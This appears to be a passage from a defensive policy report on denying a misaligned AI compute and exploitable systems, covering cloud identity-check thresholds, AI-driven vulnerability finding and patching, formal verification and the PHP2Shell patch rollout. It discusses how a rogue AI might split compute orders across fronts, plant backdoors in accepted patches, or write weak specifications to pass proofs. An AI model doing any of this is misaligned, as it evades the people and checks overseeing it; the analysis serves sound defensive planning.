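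No threshold for checks can separate dangerous customers from ordinary ones when a dangerous customer needs only enough compute to run a single copy of a capable model. One A100, which is enough for the smaller Qwen model, costs $730 to $1,460 a month, and millions of people and businesses could reasonably spend that much.

Some models don't need rented compute because they are small enough to run on a gaming GPU. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a top current-generation card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. The smaller Qwen model, with 27 billion, is under that limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for one such card match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Barnett and colleagues hope that consumer computers can stay exempt from controls, unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little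 compute. They rate the methods for restricting consumer hardware as not ready.

Running many copies is another matter, as the cost of the larger Qwen model shows.

| Copies | H100s needed | Rent per month | The same at a thirteenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $3,700–5,800 | $280–450 |
| 100 | 200 | $365,000–584,000 | $28,000–45,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | $37–58 million | $2.8–4.5 million |

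One loaded copy of a model can serve many agents at once, each a little more slowly, so there could be several times as many working agents as copies. Even so, an order for 20,000 GPUs would attract a sales manager's attention. A cloud company that checked only its largest customers could catch an AI running ten thousand copies, though not one running a single copy. An AI could spread its orders over many providers and names, but this takes more fronts and more money, and each extra account makes it more likely that somebody will notice.

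The last column comes from an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

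As costs fall, a fixed spending threshold lets customers run more AI agents without being verified. Suppose cloud companies must verify every customer who spends more than $10,000 a month. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a monthly cost of C dollars becomes C ÷ 13ᵗ after t years, and it drops below the threshold when t = ln(C ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln 13. The cost of running 100 agents as able as today's Qwen model would drop below the threshold in 17 to 19 months, and the cost of running 10,000 would do so in a little over three years.

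This is only a rough guide. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and neither would affect a limit set in calculations instead of dollars. The formula also holds the AI's ability fixed. An agent that could break into badly kept servers in 2026 may find far fewer in 2029, after defenders have used better models to repair them. The newest and most capable systems could find openings the defenders had missed, but they will probably still need a lot of hardware. So a compute threshold may keep limiting how many copies of the latest models an AI can run, even as it stops limiting older ones.

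If regulators lowered the threshold 13-fold every year to keep up, it would soon cover students, hobbyists and small companies with chatbots.

### Who bears the cost of the checks

Caixin Global (2026) reports that the technology industry expects the Remote Access Security Act to raise compliance costs and privacy concerns, because cloud companies would have to check identities more strictly and monitor what customers do. An identity check tells the company who a customer is, as a bank's does, while monitoring can reveal what a hospital or a newspaper is working on. Heim and colleagues propose relying on the information cloud companies already have for billing. That is enough to detect large training runs but not a small rogue agent, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

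Identity checks also exclude people who can't easily prove who they are, such as a researcher in a country whose documents the cloud company doesn't recognise. Requiring checks only above a certain amount of compute protects most of them, but it also lets an AI rent enough to run a few copies of itself. That seems acceptable, since a rogue AI could probably find a gaming PC to run a single copy anyway.

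Harm to competition is a serious concern, because a large cloud company can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers and a firm with 40 employees can't. Private rules can also harm competition. Faisal, citing The Information, says Nvidia demands that neoclouds give it lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any GPUs. Nvidia's chips are scarce, so its allocations help determine which of these companies grow. A chip supplier that enforces security rules this way also learns a lot about its customers' businesses.

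Independent verification services could reduce both problems. A customer would prove its identity once, and many cloud companies could accept the result instead of building their own systems or sending their customer lists to a supplier. Such a service could also detect a customer renting small amounts from thirty companies at once, which no single company can see. But it would hold a record of who rents compute and where, and it would need very good security, because a thief who broke in could impersonate any of its customers.

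## How much of the stock of vulnerabilities can AI find and fix?

A rogue AI that fails a cloud company's identity check can still take over machines whose software has flaws. Defenders can reduce the number of these machines far more easily than the supply of gaming GPUs, because one fix to a popular program removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. AI has made the search for flaws much faster. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 its models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them.

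### From a suspicion to a fix

In the accounting firm's file-sharing program, an oddly written request skips the password page. To fix that flaw, somebody has to find the mistake in the code, confirm that it is real, write and test a patch, and get the program's maintainer to accept it.

Automated searches for vulnerabilities used to rely heavily on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of malformed inputs and waits for a crash. A language model can also read the code and look for cases the programmer forgot. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

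Suspicions from reading code are often wrong, because another part of the program may already block the dangerous input. To confirm one, the AI builds the program in a sandbox and writes an input that should trigger the flaw. Memory errors are fairly easy to confirm, since a standard checking tool halts the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. The password flaw produces no such signal, because the program runs normally while it gives a stranger documents, and you can't tell that this is wrong without knowing what the password page is for. Programmers call mistakes of this kind logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of searching for them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

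Next the AI writes a patch, checks that the input that triggered the flaw no longer does so, and runs the program's existing tests. A patch can pass these checks and still block one odd request while letting through another that differs by a single character, or lock out a partner who still connects from a 2014 tablet. So a maintainer who knows the program should read the change before accepting it into the official version. Each owner then has to install the update, which causes further delays.

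pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, describes the receiving end. Under that pseudonym, one developer maintains radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs, as a hobby. In autumn 2026 an email from Anthropic arrived at one in the morning with 372 reports of flaws in its million lines of code. They included ways to reproduce the flaws, and pancake could test every one and spotted no false positives. The proposed patches were weaker. They often treated the symptom instead of the cause, ignored a design decision, or left similar mistakes in nearby code. With paid time from an employer and help from several AI tools, pancake fixed about 200 of the 372 in four days.

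AI is therefore good at finding and confirming flaws, at least those that make a program crash. Its patches are useful drafts, but someone who understands the program still has to decide whether they are right.

### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the American military research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, that tested every step except acceptance by a maintainer. *SoK* (2026), a later analysis, calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and fix flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier.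 The average patch took 45 minutes.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced patches for 11, all for Java programs, according to CyberScoop. The lack of patches for C is significant because most operating systems and much of the software that handles network traffic are written in C or C++.

The teams in DARPA's AIxCC competition spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, planted and real. An expert who charged $1,000 a day would have to find one flaw every week, and often fix it too, to match that price. DARPA's figure of about $152 per task makes the systems look somewhat cheaper than they were, because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each success, such as demonstrating or patching a flaw, as a separate task, even when several teams succeeded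 on the same flaw.

### Tools from Google and OpenAI

According to SC Media, Google introduced Big Sleep, an agent that looks for software flaws, in 2024. Its best-known early find was a memory error in SQLite, a database program used on billions of devices. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day Google reported it, before the flawed code reached an official release. CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, finds flaws and also writes patches. In its first six months it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

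OpenAI announced Aardvark in the same month and later renamed it Codex Security. Aardvark examines each change to a project's code, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox, and drafts a patch for a person to approve. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects.

Such a percentage doesn't show how many unknown flaws a tool misses. For example, pancake had early access to Daybreak, a more recent OpenAI offering, and had fixed everything it found in radare2 early in 2026. Anthropic's 372 reports came after those fixes.

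### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, works on a much larger scale. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

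Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

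Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. Its counts for 2 November 2026 include flaws of every severity that its models found over the previous year.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all suspected flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
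| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 2% |

These stages are not a strict sequence. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without review by the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers asked for that, and only 1,862 of the reports had gone through the firms. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed but had reviewed only one in six. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more bugs than they have had the capacity to pass on.

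In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't document. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. Meanwhile, for many findings, it publishes a hash, which is a code computed from the full details. Recovering the details from the hash is impractical, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash and hasn't altered it since, but not that the finding was correct.

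Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records around the beginning of September and found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the more detailed ledger showed 202 as fixed. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Of five findings reported for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, still thinks AI tools are extremely useful for finding flaws.

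Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a real vulnerability. Anthropic's 94% includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because outside input doesn't normally reach the faulty code. A security firm can correctly confirm such a flaw even though an intruder would have little use for it.

### Who does the fixing?

Between Garrity's check and 2 November, the number of patched flaws on the dashboard grew by 208, while the number of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000. At roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports that were still open, even if no more arrived. This estimate may be too high, because patches lag behind reports and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers don't announce. But maintainers would have to patch more than 50 times faster to match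 the growth in suspected flaws.

Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and drafts fixes, users patched over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times November's total for the open-source projects, even though Claude Security used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers being able to change the code themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers.

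Many of those volunteers already had too much to read. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes an agent that apologized to one project and promised to do better at reading project policies before contributing. The early AI-written bug reports were mostly worthless, and the good ones that followed took longer to handle because somebody had to act on them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch.

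Some projects want the reports sooner. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, received Mythos-based scans of two of them. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* says the scans were good enough to change the foundation's question from whether to use such scans to how to use them. In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, which gives projects the findings without waiting for human review. This is the service that sent pancake the 372 reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it leaves out projects that nobody has time to maintain, which may be the easiest for an intruder to break into.

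Money would help maintainers sort and fix the incoming reports. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, points to $12.5 million in grants that AI and software companies funded for this purpose in March 2026. If all of it went to Anthropic's 37,966 suspected flaws, it would come to about $330 per flaw, which pays for a few hours of a skilled programmer's time.

Projects could also let AI accept patches without a person reading them. This would be quick but would remove a check on whoever wrote the patch. In 2024 someone calling themselves Jia Tan, who had spent about two years doing helpful work on the compression software xz, hid a backdoor in it. A misaligned AI with a similar reputation for good patches could do the same in many projects at once. Tests might not reveal such backdoors, since they mostly check that a program does what it should and can easily miss something extra it does for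 an intruder.

### How many flaws are left?

Nobody knows how many flaws exist, so the share AI has found is also unknown. Planting flaws and counting how many a search finds gives a rough estimate. The AI Cyber Challenge finalists found 86% of the planted flaws, but planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones. If real flaws had been equally easy to find, the 18 they found would have been 86% of about 21, leaving only three in 54 million lines of code, which is very hard to believe. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the contest produced 27 confirmed real flaws in all, and one team's tool has since found 62 across 26 projects, though some of those were probably in code outside the contest.

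Repeated searches of the same program also suggest that many flaws remain. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mythos Preview's 271 followed within a few months. In radare2, pancake used AI tools to look for mistakes similar to those Anthropic had reported, and the list grew from 372 to roughly 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

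By contrast, heavily examined programs such as curl may have few flaws left that present models can find. Experts have examined curl for decades, and only one of Mythos Preview's five findings in it was a confirmed vulnerability.

To deny a misaligned AI usable vulnerabilities, the number of flaws defenders find matters less than whether they find the same ones the AI would. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its maintainers fix 100. If an AI then finds ten of the original flaws at random, about nine will still work. But if some flaws are much easier to find and everyone tends to find those first, fixing the easiest 100 could mean that none of the AI's ten work. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws, since Garrity counted 18 that somebody had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

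Even if the defenders' models find many of the same flaws as a misaligned AI, that helps little when the AI can also find flaws they miss. It is better to write software so that whole kinds of flaw can't occur.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

A program written in C can set aside space for 32 characters and then write a 33rd into the adjacent memory. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes take over the program. Such memory errors make up about two thirds of the 95 vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard that have public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of known flaws. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the share at 70% for vulnerabilities in general.

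Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Java checks each memory access while the program runs and blocks any that fall outside the allotted space. Rust makes similar checks, and its compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, also rejects many unsafe uses of memory before the program runs.

Android provides good evidence that this works in a large codebase. In November 2025 Google reported that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and caught it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%.

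Google got most of that improvement by writing new code in Rust, without translating its old code. It argued that old code gradually becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. That argument is weaker now that Mythos Preview has found old flaws that people had missed despite years of searching, in programs such as OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

This makes automatic translation of old code more attractive. DARPA started a programme to translate C into Rust in 2024, and Anthropic lists rebuilding old codebases in memory-safe languages among the uses of Mythos Preview. But a literal translation gains little, because C programs use memory in ways that Rust's rules forbid. The translator has to mark much of the new code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's protections. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof-checking system, attributes about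 two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code. To get the full benefit, an AI has to redesign how the program manages memory while preserving its behaviour, including any quirks that other programs rely on. Android's results are for code that people designed for Rust from the start, so a translated program may do worse.

Translating code into Rust also preserves logic bugs. One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The mistake was in how wolfSSL checked certificates, not in how it handled memory, so a faithful Rust translation would have had the same flaw.

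Adding protection to the existing C code takes less work. CodeMender did this for part of libwebp, an image library, by adding notes on the size of each piece of memory so that the compiler could insert checks. Google said these checks would have stopped attackers from exploiting the libwebp flaw they used against iPhones in 2023, as well as most other buffer overflows (writes past the end of a piece of memory) in the same code.

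### Proofs in place of tests

Formal verification can remove logic bugs as well as memory errors. Somebody writes a specification, which states a property the program should have, such as "the server sends a document only in answer to a request with a valid login". A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code has this property for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. With such a proof, the accounting firm's server could not have accepted the odd request, even though nobody had thought to test it.

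Writing such proofs suits AI because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker will reject a wrong proof and the AI can try again. A misaligned AI might get a hidden flaw past a tired maintainer, but a sound checker will reject a false proof whatever the AI intended. The AI could still cheat by writing a specification that demands too little, so people need to check the specification themselves.

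Until recently, formal verification took too much work to use on most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which, over a few weeks, Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

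The project began with tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has continuously fuzzed important open-source software since 2016. Each test feeds data into part of a library, and OSS-Fuzz runs it on as many inputs as time allows. Claude had to prove that no input could make the test fail.

### What Claude proved, and what it left unproved

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 fuzz tests, about two per library. For each test, they show that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The proofs apply to the compiled instructions rather than the source code, so they hold even if the compiler made a mistake.

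The proofs do not show that a library gives the right answers. A library could pass even if it displayed every photograph upside down or accepted a forged certificate. The proofs also do not cover any parts of a library that the 239 tests never use.

The guarantee also depends on a model of the computer. Claude reasoned about programs that run a single thread of instructions, with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a type of processor called RISC-V. Most servers use other processors. The same source code compiled for one of those is probably safer because Claude fixed the bugs it came across, but the proof doesn't apply to it. In some cases the proof applies only to the version that Claude patched, so it doesn't protect a company that still runs the old one. For some tests, Claude could not complete a proof.

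Two other projects have since moved closer to the software people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a whole demonstration program for Linux on x86, the type of processor in most servers. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified library behind the Signal messaging app, compiled for the type of processor in most phones. Among other things, the agents proved that the two sides authenticate each other and that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read past messages.

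The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody has to read because software checks them. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the description of how the processor behaves. One mistake in those lines could make a correct proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the Signal project supports their point, since its specifications needed human guidance while agents wrote the proofs on their own.

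Bugs can also remain in the software surrounding the proved code. kirancodes.me reports that ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a common compression library, in the Lean system. Somebody then used Claude to look for bugs. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The search found two bugs that the proofs did not cover, one of them in the runtime, the support software that Lean programs need to run.

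Codebase size limits what formal verification can do in the near term. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the safer investment. That range excludes browsers and most operating systems, but includes many of the small libraries they use to open images, compress files and encrypt connections. Those libraries are good places to start because they handle data from untrusted sources.

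Finding and fixing flaws removes only those that today's models can detect, so a later, more capable AI may find many others. A proof that software meets its specification rules out every violation of that specification, however capable the attacker is. A very capable AI would then have to exploit a mistake in the specification, a fault in the hardware or an employee who has a password.

### What no patch covers

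An AI could still break into some systems even if their software had no bugs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on exposed credentials, and some of the weaknesses in FakeCorp were default passwords and bad configurations. Searching for bugs doesn't reveal these problems, because the software is working as designed.

Multi-factor authentication, in which a login requires something besides a password, makes a leaked password much less useful. Anthropic recommends it to organisations alongside safer default settings and thorough logs, partly because none of these depends on a patch arriving in time. It works well for people but not for the keys that programs use to log in to each other, because nobody is present to confirm the login when a program such as an overnight backup runs. Those keys need short lifetimes and narrow permissions. AI can also search code and public files for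 exposed keys, but someone still has to cancel each one and replace it without breaking the programs that use it.

Misconfiguration is harder to define than a software flaw. A publicly readable folder is appropriate for a museum's press photographs but not for an accounting firm's tax returns. An AI auditing a network can list everything open to the public, but to identify mistakes it needs to know what each organisation meant to share, and often no one has written that down. Safer defaults help because they keep folders closed unless an administrator chooses to open them.

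Intruders can also get access by deceiving people. At one Glasswing partner bank, someone took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the fraud. A bank can also protect itself by calling the customer back on a number it already has before sending a large sum. This takes a few minutes per transfer, and the clerk doesn't have to judge whether the voice on the first call belonged to the customer, a criminal or an AI.

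## Why do flaws stay exploitable after a fix exists?

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by November 2026, but those flaws remain exploitable on any computer running an older version of the affected software.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in the accounting firm's file-sharing program on 1 March and reports it privately to the developers. They release a patch on 1 May with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and rates its severity. The firm's administrator installs the patch on 13 June.

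The server was vulnerable the whole time, but until 1 May an attacker had to discover the flaw independently. After that, anyone could compare the old and new versions of the program and see what the developers had changed. A vague advisory doesn't prevent this comparison, and releasing the patch without any notice would leave owners unaware that it was urgent. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a specialist days or weeks, but AI agents can now do much of that work.

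Developers can keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready and give the patch early to the companies that run the most machines. This agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, helps only if nobody leaks the details or finds the same flaw in the meantime.

### Slow owners and fast attackers

The best-known figures on patching come from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. According to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), they are based on more than a billion anonymised records from the security company Qualys. The records cover flaws that attackers have already exploited, which the American cyber agency CISA lists publicly. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that about 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, though this presumably covers only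 the flaws that organisations finished fixing. An organisation that has patched 990 of its 1,000 servers counts as unfinished, so the share of patched machines is higher than 26%.

Owners have also had more to fix. *Security Stagflation*, by CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. If both figures describe the same kind of flaw, an organisation that fixed 38 out of 100 one year fixed 39 out of 150 the next, leaving more unfixed even though its staff did as much work.

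Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers found that the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven days. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

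This average leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and a few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull it far below zero. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, so most are never exploited. A patch that arrives after attacks begin can still matter, because more attackers may follow. Help Net Security describes flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited after it.

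Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that software flaws accounted for 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed, and stolen passwords for 13%. Verizon collected its data before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the figures in its next report may be worse.

### Late patches and patches nobody installs

The epidemic model can show how much these delays matter. If each compromised machine would compromise four others when none are immune, the spread stops once 75% of machines are immune. Suppose a share u of owners never install the patch, half of the others have installed it after m days, three quarters after 2m days, and so on. The immune share after t days is then (1 − u) × (1 − 2^(−t/m)). The table gives the number of days until this share reaches 75%.

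| Owners who never install the patch | Half of the others install it within 43 days | Within 7 days | Within 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 111 days | 18 days | 2.6 days |
| 20% | 172 days | 28 days | 4 days |
| 25% or more | never | never | never |

The 43-day column is pessimistic because Verizon's median measures when an organisation finishes patching its last machine. Even so, the worm in FakeCorp reached half of the network in only about five days. If willing owners patched within a day, that would defeat a worm that slow in most of these cases, but no patching speed is enough if a quarter of the machines never get the patch.

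### Two years from the first sign to a fix

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which researchers had named PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, either flaw let someone without an account run commands on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month audit funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body. The budget was too small to cover all of PHP. In 2024, while fixing one of the problems the auditors found, a developer noticed a weakness in how PHP manages memory, but nobody could find a practical way to exploit it.

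The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the weakness remained for two more years. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and few people understood the code well enough to help. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

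In 2026, AI-assisted audits revealed how serious the weakness was. The security firm Calif started examining PHP on 30 July, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI reported the underlying fault the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another route to it on 24 August. The foundation then made the repair its top priority. Patches came out 71 days after the first two reports.

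If three groups of defenders can find the same fault within two weeks, attackers may find it during the embargo too. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

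### A leak two days before release

The maintainers had planned to publish the patches on 22 October, after the biggest web hosts had received them. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how that plan failed. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, along with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. The leak included no technical details. The PHP team brought the release forward by one day but couldn't publish immediately, because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. About five hours after the leak began, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The firm deleted the video, but others had already copied it.

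Many organisations disconnected their systems rather than wait. Government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Disconnecting is crude, but it works against an unknown exploit and needs no patch. The owner of a news archive can disconnect it more easily than a hospital can disconnect patient records that it needs all night.

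InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that people who run servers spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed.

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

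### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan saw none of the attempts to exploit the flaws succeed on the first day. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The flaws were hard to exploit, but a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

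By 23 October, criminals who run Mirai, a program that hijacks devices for use in large-scale attacks, had joined the PHP2Shell attacks. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers had also found a way around a memory protection that hindered the attackers, but that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. Break-ins were confirmed within days, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, but the victims were decoys that a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable.

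The most serious claim came on 28 October, when *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in a campaign against targets in four countries, and had got into a network linked to the US government. This is a single trade report, so it deserves some caution.

On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), one of them existed because the October patch was incomplete. Even owners who had quickly installed that patch therefore had to update again. The Hacker News reported that the maintainers said the flaws they rated critical affected only unusual set-ups.

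Whittaker credits the early distribution to large web hosts with preventing many break-ins, but thinks the world was also lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Nobody can say how much each contributed. The case is good evidence that a small group can get a fix to much of the internet before attackers have the details, but poor evidence about what would happen with an easier flaw, or with a misaligned AI that was as skilled as the systems that helped find these two flaws and so didn't need to wait for somebody to publish a working exploit.

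### Machines that can't take the patch

The October patches covered four versions of PHP. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Some Linux distributors adapt fixes for old versions, often for paying customers. Otherwise the owner must move to a newer version, which may break a website whose original developer has left. In other cases nobody has written a patch. The Hacker News describes two flaws in Kaltura's video player library that were still unpatched in August 2026 because the organisation coordinating the disclosure couldn't reach the company.

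Many owners don't know they have the vulnerable software. Sanabria, a security analyst, lists twelve-year-old home routers, storage devices and corporate network equipment among the products that contain PHP. Their owners can't install PHP's patch themselves and have to wait for the device's maker to include it in an update, if the maker still supports the product. Routers and similar devices also often lack the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that spies target them for this reason.

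Industrial and medical equipment can be difficult to patch. A chemical plant may run for months without a break, and stopping it to restart a controller costs far more than the security staff's yearly budget. A hospital may need the maker's approval before changing any software on a scanner. The WannaCry worm infected scanners in British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used.

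The usual defense is to put such machines on a separate network that accepts only the few connections they need. Sanabria considers devices with embedded PHP low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. That reasoning holds for an attacker on the internet, but it is weaker for an AI that has already taken over an office computer on the same network, as the worm in FakeCorp did many times.

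### The queue in front of the maintainers

Owners can't install a patch until somebody writes it, and AI has given the people who write patches more reports to read. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) wrote that between 1 July and 14 October the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced. Ruling out a report that consists of raw model output and a crash nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

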